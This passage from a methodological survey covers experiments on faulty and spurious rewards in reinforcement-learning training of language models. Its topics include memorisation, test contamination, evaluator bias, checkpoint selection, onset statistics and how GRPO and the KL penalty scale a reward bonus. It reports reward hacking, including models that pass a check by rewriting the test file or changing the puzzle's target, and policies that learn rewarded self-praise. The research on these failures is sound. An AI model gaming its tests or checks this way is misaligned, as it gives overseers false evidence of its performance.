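### Memorised test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued that random rewards merely helped Qwen models recall test problems from their pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

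The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and brought marginal gains at best. This fits the memorisation account, but the experiment changed the training problems as well as the test. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, unlike the reward for MATH-500. Long calculations were hard for the model, so random rewards may have failed because of the problems' difficulty, whether or not the model had seen them before.

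The template also accounts for some of the original gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowered the starting accuracy of Qwen's base models, so much of the apparent progress on MATH-500 only restored accuracy the models already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to claims of improved reasoning. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform the untrained model with better prompts, such as ones that include a few worked examples.

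Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, which recovered many of the correct answers gained in training. They identified layers 18 to 20 as where recall begins, and could raise or lower accuracy on the contaminated problems by scaling selected neurons there.

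However, they counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which is true of any problem that training helped with. Llama is also a weak control because spurious rewards had not improved it, which left little improvement to trace.

### Model strength and prior fit

Chen and colleagues proposed that strong models gain from random rewards because the rewards do them less damage. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, replacing the correct reward with coin flips costs those responses an average of

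n·(G − n)/G

in reward measured relative to the group mean. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is all of the signal that the correct responses would have received, since coin flips favour them by nothing on average. The formula therefore explains why random rewards do little harm to a strong model better than it explains why they help.

To test whether memorisation accounts for the gains, Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model distilled from a stronger reasoning model. It improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. They concluded that memorisation does not account for the gains, but they note signs of MATH-500 contamination in both models used to make the distilled Llama. Their comparison suggests that memorisation is not sufficient for a gain, but showing that a gain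 can occur without it would need a cleaner test. Shao and colleagues had seen the 1.5-billion-parameter model improve under random rewards, though more slowly than the larger one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran that cleaner test in *Mirage or Method?*. They measured the prior fit between a model and a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. They also repeated the unfinished-problem check on logic tasks and found no exact completions on the Operation task, which involves applying newly defined rules.

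| Model and task | Prior fit | Before training (%) | Random reward (%) | Correct reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Strong | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | Strong | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning) | Weak | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so a model can improve under them without having memorised the answers or belonging to the Qwen family. However, a model's prior fit to a task does not fully predict whether it will improve. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.5% to 10.2% under random rewards on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Wu, Wang and colleagues had classed as a weak fit.

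### The position in late 2026

In September 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues) reported a more tightly controlled experiment using two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model. The earlier checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had been trained on 5 billion more tokens, from a mixture that included more curated and task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers gave these responses random rewards. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, with 16 runs for each combination.

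| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical responses and rewards, so response quality cannot be the whole explanation. However, most of the gain in the second row comes from its best run, which rose by 66.5 points. The other fifteen runs gained less than half a point on average. The gain in the last row does not depend on a single run.

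Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. So the wording around a question can affect training even when the question is meaningless.

The choice of prompts also matters. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts. When it was trained on 10,000 general chat prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so either difference could be responsible. With a version of OLMo 3 as the starting model, random rewards on 100 mathematics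 prompts instead lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 86% to about 32%.

No single explanation covers all these results. Memorisation probably explains a good part of the Qwen gains on MATH-500, but it cannot explain gains on newly generated arithmetic. The role of clipping is unsettled because two teams got opposite results. Model strength and prior fit help predict which models will gain, but they don't explain how random rewards produce the gain. Mao and colleagues also leave the mechanism open, and suggest that the model may just become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

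The dispute has at least established that the starting model can determine the result, and naming the model family does not identify that model precisely enough. Mao and colleagues found that the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across twelve OLMo-2 checkpoints from the later phase of training.

### Changing the starting model on purpose

Other researchers have varied the starting model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which they must find an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model can edit the file that contains the puzzle and the file that tests the solution. Passing the test earns the training reward, and the model can pass it by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. A separate check against the original puzzle supplies the clean score and identifies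 the hacks.

Of eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The others got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models that had not hacked to imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B still almost never hacked. After reinforcement learning, both Qwen models hacked in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. Starting models that hack at similar rates can therefore respond very differently to the same faulty reward.

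Fine-tuning also taught the models how to do the task, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cheating examples. In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues came closer to isolating it by keeping the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and making 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In all three small models they tested, hacking began later at 5% than at the higher shares. Qwen2.5-3B ended with a hacking rate of about 0.19 at 5%, and between 0.45 and 0.52 at the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 0.8 at every share.

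The models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this difference to the fine-tuning examples, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in size. The gap between their hacking rates also depended on the sampling temperature, falling from 35.6 points at temperature 0 to 25.0 points at temperature 1.

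Clay and colleagues controlled the starting behaviour more directly. They rewarded only responses that contained one exact film quotation. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another copy to avoid it.

| Model | Unmodified: before (%) | Unmodified: after (%) | Raised: before (%) | Raised: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
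| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

Every copy trained to avoid the quotation stayed at 0.00%. The largest unmodified model also learned nothing, because it never produced the quotation and so never earned the reward. Similarly, if the starting model never produces the trigger for an injected bonus, the biased arm will match the clean arm, and the experimenters may wrongly conclude that the policy is robust to the error.

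A low starting success rate matters less when the reward gives partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem that it initially solved in 3.92% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while a reward that also gave credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. A copy of the model that had been trained to avoid the right answer stayed at zero under both rewards.

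Fine-tuning may change more than the rate of the target behaviour. In the quotation experiment, 80% of the examples used to raise the rate were other film quotations. A model fine-tuned for the same time on only those other quotations would be a better control than the unmodified model, since it would have the same side effects.

### Repeating the whole comparison

Experimenters should therefore keep one starting model within a comparison, then repeat the whole comparison on another model family and on fresh problems. Shao and colleagues recommend checking methods on diverse models, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues recommend uncontaminated tests.

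The repeat on the second model must include every arm, because experimenters who train only the biased arm have no control and can't calculate the difference between the two. That difference was very different in two studies. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points. On the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining, Mao and colleagues found mean gains of 79.5 points under correct rewards and 4.3 under random ones, a difference of about 75 points. The tasks also differed, but the contrast shows that results from a single model can be badly misleading.

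Fresh problems can come from a generator or from a source published after the model's training cutoff. They should be about as hard for the starting model as the original problems, or a failed repeat could reflect the difference in difficulty. It also helps to change the model and the problems separately before changing both. If the effect appears in one model family but not in another, the experimenters should report the two results side by side, along with how often each starting model produced the trigger before training.

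## What to measure, and at what point in training

Even when the arms differ only in their reward, the result depends on what the experimenters log and at which points in training they compare the arms.

### Three curves

Every run should log its training reward, its clean score and its trigger rate, which is the share of responses that contain the trigger. The clean arm needs a trigger rate too, because its policy may drift towards the trigger without any bonus.

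Suppose a reward adds 0.5 for self-praise, and three runs from the same starting model end differently:

| | Training reward | Clean score | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Real improvement | 0.76 | 0.75 | 2% |
| Harmless use of the trigger | 1.15 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Exploitation that costs quality | 0.95 | 0.50 | 90% |

Training reward rises in all three runs, and it rises more in the run that got worse than in the run that simply improved. The clean score separates the run that got worse from the other two, and the trigger rate shows in which of those two the model learned to praise itself.

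A run can also end up better than the starting model but worse than it would have been without the error. Wang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a reward bonus for certain words. Its score on the HealthBench benchmark rose from 42.8 to 44.4, but the clean arm reached 47.4. Comparing the biased run only with the starting model would have missed this 3-point gap.

For a bonus, the gap between training reward and clean score is α times the detector's firing rate. Under a false-accept rule, a policy could add the trigger to every correct answer without creating a gap, so experimenters should log the trigger rate separately for right and wrong answers.

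Researchers can draw similar curves for errors they did not inject. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward by judging answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers to a separate benchmark. There was no known trigger to count, so the researchers tracked the share of criteria that the cheap judge accepted and the expensive one rejected. In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%.

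### An evaluator without the injected preference

The judge that produces the clean score must not share the preference that the experimenters injected. If it gives self-praising answers an extra 0.1 and the trigger rate rises from 0 to 90%, the clean score gains 0.09 from that bonus alone, which could hide a real loss of the same size. With a judge that penalizes self-praise, the score would fall even if the answers were otherwise as good as before.

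Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in a judge cannot make the two curves diverge, because it shifts the whole curve by a constant. That is true if the bias is the same for every response, but a fixed bias toward one feature shifts the curve further as the policy uses that feature more. They accept that their test cannot rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also examined the responses. Late in training, the model trained on the full rubric gave answers that were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports their interpretation.

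In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on the instruction-following test IFBench, against 33.3 for the clean arm. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the biased model scored 10.5 and the clean arm 8.5, so the bonus would have appeared to help if this had been the only benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the habits their biased models had learned.

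Judges with a common origin may also share preferences that the experimenters did not inject. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing models with judges that gave only a verdict and with judges that reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge rated the policy from the verdict-only judge higher in seven of eight matched settings. However, the reference judge also gave verdicts without reasoning, all the judges came from the Qwen3 family, and the smaller ones had been trained on the reference judge's labels. A different Qwen3 judge preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only arm opened with the same line.

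If an exact checker exists, using it avoids the problem. Otherwise, experimenters can test the evaluator on matched pairs, as they test the reward. A judge from another model family is a sensible choice, but it needs the same test.

### Scoring what the policy writes now

Testing a judge once on a stored set of responses takes little compute, but it can miss errors the judge makes on responses the policy writes later. In the story-writing experiment, the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories at every model size, but they usually trained the worse policy.

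The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause. A second comparison avoids this problem by using several checkpoints of one reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy on the fixed pairs rose from 79.2% at step 250 of its own training to 82.3% at step 300, but training with the step-250 checkpoint produced the better policy.

Experimenters should grade fresh responses from the policy at every checkpoint. Plesner and colleagues measured each model-based verifier's accuracy on the changing outputs of the policy it was training. These measurements are useful for finding new errors but not for ranking two verifiers, because each verifier graded different responses. A fixed set of responses is useful for that ranking, and for checking that a judge accessed through a commercial service has not changed during the experiment.

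### Plotting quality against distance

Gao and colleagues introduced a way of drawing these curves that many later studies copied. They plotted the score from their gold reward model against the policy's distance from the starting model, which they defined as

d = √KL

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" varied the trained reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters and optimised against them by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the initial policy has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of about 5.9 nats (using natural logarithms). For reinforcement learning, researchers usually estimate KL by sampling responses from the current policy and comparing their probabilities under the current and initial policies.

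If R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the bonus and the KL weight that share those letters. The α term describes the gain from optimisation, and the β term describes how the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies optimised against them could move further before quality fell.

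Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula, which they proposed after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and which then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting model, because its slope is infinite there.

Later work extended the curves to methods that need no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) still used a gold model, which reached 75.2% accuracy on held-out preference data,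 so a "gold" score can still differ noticeably from human judgement.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model of the problem. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once the KL divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing it further brings no more gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the useful KL by only about 6 nats. In experiments covering that range of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the √log M curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so nobody has yet tested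 the rule by training a policy. If it holds there, policies trained on rewards learned from different amounts of data will reach their peak gain at different KLs, and at the same KL one may still be improving while the other is past its peak.

### Where to stop

Experimenters can compare arms after equal steps, at equal KL or at equal training reward. Suppose two arms have different bonuses:

| Step | Arm A: KL | Arm A: training reward | Arm A: clean score | Arm B: KL | Arm B: training reward | Arm B: clean score |
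|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 20 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

After 300 steps, arm A has a lower clean score than arm B, 0.58 against 0.62. Arm A reaches a KL of 10 at step 200 and arm B at step 300. Compared at that KL, arm B has the lower clean score, 0.62 against 0.66. Arm B's clean score is also slightly lower when both arms have a training reward of 0.80.

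Comparing runs at equal steps shows which error does more damage within a given training budget. Comparing them at equal KL shows which does more damage for a given change in the policy, and comparing them at equal training reward shows how much quality each policy lost in reaching that reward. In this example, A's error does more harm per step because the policy moves faster under it, but B's does more harm per unit of KL.

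Whether a study measures training by KL or by steps may explain an apparent disagreement about policy size. Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, and under a reasoning judge their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training at about step 460. Larger policies might reach the same KL in fewer steps, but Gao and colleagues' larger policy gained less KL per step than the smaller one, so the two studies may really conflict.

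Equal KL is a poor basis for comparing different training algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. They point out that a policy can move far without affecting the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the training reward.

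Stopping every arm at the same training reward has a different weakness, because arms with different errors have different reward scales. If the clean score runs from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.5 raises the maximum reward to 1.5, whereas flipping 20% of the verdicts lowers the maximum expected reward to 0.8. Some arms may therefore be unable to reach the chosen level. This stopping point works better for comparing policies or algorithms under one faulty reward.

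For most comparisons of reward errors, the main result should compare the arms after equal numbers of training steps, with a plot against KL beside it, because matching the arms on KL or training reward removes part of the error's effect. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, adapted the learning rate to a fixed KL target per update. It also measured how far each final policy had moved, but did not use that distance to decide when to stop training. The distances were too similar to explain the differences in outcome.

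### Choosing the checkpoint

Many papers report the best checkpoint of each run, which can hide the damage in an experiment on reward errors. Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, and reported both the best score and the mean over steps 400 to 600. The scores below come from the expensive judge and the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Arm | Medical: best (%) | Medical: late mean (%) | Science: best (%) | Science: late mean (%) |
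|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% ignored | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% ignored | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The remedy makes little difference when policies are compared at their best checkpoints. When scores are averaged late in training, it shows a 7-point gain on science, because the policy trained on the full rubric had collapsed further by then. The smaller medical differences could be chance, since each arm had only one run.

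The order of the arms can depend on whether they are compared at their peaks or at the end of training. Raychev and colleagues rated policies by Elo. A policy trained with their fine-tuned reasoning judge peaked at 803 and finished at 501. The policy trained with the same judge without fine-tuning peaked lower but finished higher, at 542.

Picking the best checkpoint also requires the clean score, which a developer unaware of the reward error would not have. If they picked by training reward instead, they would often keep one of the last checkpoints, which may be among the most damaged.

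Comparing peak scores also unfairly favors runs with more checkpoints. Suppose a policy's true quality stays constant and each evaluation has random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 5 evaluations will be about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 2.8 points too high, so the run with more evaluations will score about a point higher by chance. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their peak scores and add a comparison at a common training step.

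A fairer rule is to decide before any run starts on a window late in training, and to average the clean score over that window in every arm. Experimenters who want to know how good a policy could be with well-timed early stopping should give every run the same evaluation schedule, choose each run's checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another.

### Onset as a time-to-event measure

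Onset is a waiting time, like the time until a patient relapses, and some runs end before the event occurs. Before training, the experimenters need to set a threshold, such as a trigger rate of 25%, that is well above both the starting model's rate and the detector's false-alarm rate. Requiring two consecutive evaluations above the threshold prevents a single noisy reading from counting as onset. Applying the same threshold to the clean arm shows how often a policy crosses it without an injected error.

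Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so reporting several is better. Wang and colleagues, for example, used 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the earliest, latest and most common onset.

Runs that never exploit the error also belong in the analysis. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, six of eight unmodified models never learned to hack. The average onset of hacking in the other two would describe only the susceptible models. Statisticians call runs like the other six censored, because hacking would begin, if at all, after the last step observed.

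Suppose five runs of one arm should last 400 steps, but a hardware fault stops run 3 at step 220.

| Run | Last step | Onset at 10% | Onset at 25% | Onset at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
| 2 | 400 | 150 | 180 | 240 |
| 3 | 220 | 200 | none | none |
| 4 | 400 | 250 | 300 | none |
| 5 | 400 | none | none | none |

At the 25% threshold, dropping runs 3 and 5 gives a median onset of 180. Treating their last steps as onsets gives 220. Both figures are too early, because run 3 had not exploited the error when it stopped and run 5 never did.

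The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical research, uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each onset, it multiplies the share of runs still free of exploitation by the fraction of the remaining runs that got past that step:

- At step 120, one of five runs starts exploiting the error, so the share falls to 4/5 = 0.80.
- At step 180, one of the remaining four does, so the share falls to 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60.
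- Run 3 leaves at step 220 and the share stays at 0.60.
- At step 300, one of the remaining two does, so the share falls to 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30.

The median onset is step 300, the first step at which the share is 0.50 or lower. The same calculation gives a median of step 200 at the 10% threshold. At the 50% threshold, the share never falls below 0.53, so the median onset is later than step 400. The policies in this arm often start using the trigger by the middle of training, but fewer than half use it in most of their responses by the end. These medians are rough because there are only five runs.

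*SimHack*, which forecasts the step at which half of a policy's rollouts are hacks, assigns the last step to runs that never reach that threshold. If all runs have the same length, this doesn't change the median when more than half reach the threshold, but it makes the median equal to the run length when fewer do. That probably happened in one of its eight test settings, which had a lower learning rate. In that setting, the forecast and an estimate from five real runs both had exactly zero error. Leaving out that setting raises the average forecast error from 11.3% to 12.9%.

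Kaplan–Meier assumes that a run's early end is unrelated to how close the run was to exploiting the error. Hardware faults usually meet this assumption, but it fails if researchers stop a run because its outputs look strange, or if a policy learns to write such long answers that the program runs out of memory. Experimenters should therefore record why each run ended, and rerun any that stopped for reasons related to the policy's behaviour.

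## Setting and varying the intensity of the error

The intensity of an error affects when a policy starts to exploit it and how much quality the policy then loses. Papers usually report the value the experimenters set, either α for a bonus or p for the share of verdicts flipped. But two experiments with the same α can put very different pressure on the policy, and in some set-ups a tenfold change in α makes no difference.

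### What GRPO does to the size of a bonus

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged. A bonus of 0.5 on clean scores between 0 and 1 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 5 on scores between 0 and 10.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to correct a checker's errors by rescaling its verdicts. GRPO's normalisation step would have cancelled the rescaling, so they applied the correction after that step.

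The effect of the bonus depends on its size relative to the spread of the clean scores. Suppose a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, and one of each contains the trigger. The clean scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the middle two responses earn the bonus. The last column gives the average advantage of the two responses with the trigger minus that of the two without it.

| α | Right, no trigger | Right, trigger | Wrong, trigger | Wrong, no trigger | Gap due to trigger |
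|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.09 | −0.90 | −1.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 | 1.79 |
| 10 | −0.90 | 1.09 | 0.90 | −1.09 | 1.99 |

Raising α from 0.1 to 1 makes the gap seven times as large, but raising it from 1 to 10 adds only about 40%. If the trigger and the clean score are unrelated within the group, the gap is

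α/σ, where σ² = Var(r_clean) + α²·Var(b)

The bonus appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect levels off.

If the four clean scores tie, only the bonus separates the total scores, and the advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1 whether α is 0.001 or 10. Only a much smaller α would noticeably shrink them, because training software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Plesner and colleagues' code uses a constant of 0.000001, so a bonus of 0.001 still produces advantages of about ±0.998.

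The advantage is even larger when the trigger is rare. If only one response in a tied group contains it, that response's advantage again doesn't depend on α. It is √7 (about 2.6) in a group of 8 and √63 (about 7.9) in a group of 64.

The intensity of a bonus depends on how often clean scores tie, which changes during training. With right-or-wrong scoring and groups of 8, less than 1% of groups tie when the policy answers a prompt correctly half the time. This share rises to 43% when the policy is correct 90% of the time, and to 85% at 98%. The policy learns nothing from a tied group unless there is a bonus, and then it learns only to produce the trigger.

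Judges that give fractional scores rarely produce exact ties, but near-ties have a similar effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus random noise, and shows that after division by the group's standard deviation, every prompt contributes the same variance to the update, even if its score differences are mostly noise. Suppose half of a group's responses contain the trigger, α is 0.1, and the answers are equally good. The gap due to the trigger after division is 1.41 if the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, but 0.49 if it has a standard deviation of 0.2. Replacing the judge can therefore change the intensity of the error even if α stays the same.

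Groups of two are the extreme case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. If the better answer's reward is 0.30 higher, a bonus of 0.29 for the worse answer has no effect on the update, while a bonus of 0.31 reverses it completely.

### A sweep in which the coefficient made no difference

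*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly misleading a small coefficient can be. In its experiments, language models trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, and earned a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, they also earned a bonus for predicting their next observation, equal to the change in prediction accuracy times a coefficient. The bonus looked harmless because it could add at most 0.1 to the reward over a whole task.

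But in many groups every rollout failed, so the remaining differences came from the bonus and a similarly small penalty for invalid actions, and the division scaled them up to full size. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in the failed groups were between 7.2 and 9.1 in size, with no trend across the three levels. They could exceed those in the example above because the software pooled up to 200 individual steps before dividing. All three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%, compared with 49.5% for a run without the bonus.

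Two further runs suggest that the division caused the collapse. When Wang kept the bonus but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, success reached 51.6%, against 52.6% for a matching run with no bonus. Keeping the division but dropping the groups in which every rollout failed gave 39.6%. Most of these comparisons rest on single runs, but the differences from the collapsed runs are far larger than the evaluation noise.

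Wang's algebra also predicts that the coefficient changes the update in a failed group only when the bonus and the penalty are of similar size. If either accounts for nearly all the spread, changing the coefficient has no effect. A sweep can therefore look flat because all its levels fall on one side of the range where the coefficient matters.

*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, also warns that in any weighted sum of rewards, the component with the highest variance can dominate the advantage whatever its weight. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each component separately before adding them. This gives α a more consistent meaning, because a tie in the clean scores no longer magnifies the bonus. In Wang's experiments, a method of this kind prevented the collapse, but success remained below the matching baselines.

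Experimenters studying how standard GRPO responds to an error should keep the division by the standard deviation and log how often clean scores tie. Those studying how behaviour depends on α itself will get a clearer answer by subtracting the mean without dividing, though that answer applies to a different algorithm.

### What the KL penalty adds

When training includes a KL penalty, the effect of a bonus also depends on β. For one prompt, such training looks for the policy π that maximises

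Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sums run over all possible responses y, R is the training reward and π_ref is the starting model. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, we include a multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

R(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − μ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every response, so solving for π(y) gives

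π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

Now let R be the clean score plus α·b. The bonus multiplies the weight of every response that contains the trigger by exp(α/β). If the trigger and the clean score are independent in the starting model's responses, the clean score affects responses with and without the trigger equally and cancels out. This leaves

odds of the trigger after training = odds before × exp(α/β)

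where the odds are the probability that a response contains the trigger divided by the probability that it does not. For a trigger that starts at 1%, the formula predicts these rates:

| α | exp(α/β) at β = 0.1 | Trigger rate at β = 0.1 | Trigger rate at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 17% | 4.3% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 60% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 60% |

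The bonus α affects the trigger rate only through the ratio α/β, so a bonus of 1.0 at β = 0.2 has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5 at β = 0.1. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying the whole reward by c is equivalent to dividing β by c, since c·R/β = R/(β/c). Scaling up the whole reward to strengthen an error therefore also weakens the penalty, so the policy will exploit the clean score harder as well.

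A trigger that lowers quality needs a larger bonus to become equally common. If responses with the trigger score 0.2 lower but are otherwise distributed in the same way, the multiplier becomes exp((α − 0.2)/β). With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the trigger then appears in 17% of responses instead of 60%.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough, but many runs stop earlier. Without a KL penalty, it implies that any positive bonus eventually leads the policy to produce the trigger every time, provided the policy can produce it and doing so doesn't lower the rest of the reward. In that case, α affects only how soon this happens.

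Standard GRPO also does not optimise this objective exactly. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that a similar result requires subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation σ, along with a different form of the KL penalty. To adapt the formula roughly to GRPO with large groups, we can replace α with α/σ. When clean scores tie, σ is at most α/2, so α/σ is at least 2. At β = 0.1, the trigger's odds then rise by a factor of at least exp(20), whatever the value of α. The table is therefore more useful for choosing levels to test than for predicting the final trigger rate of a GRPO run.

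### Flipped verdicts and Youden's J

Random flips shrink the gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, measures what remains of it:

J = true accept rate − false accept rate

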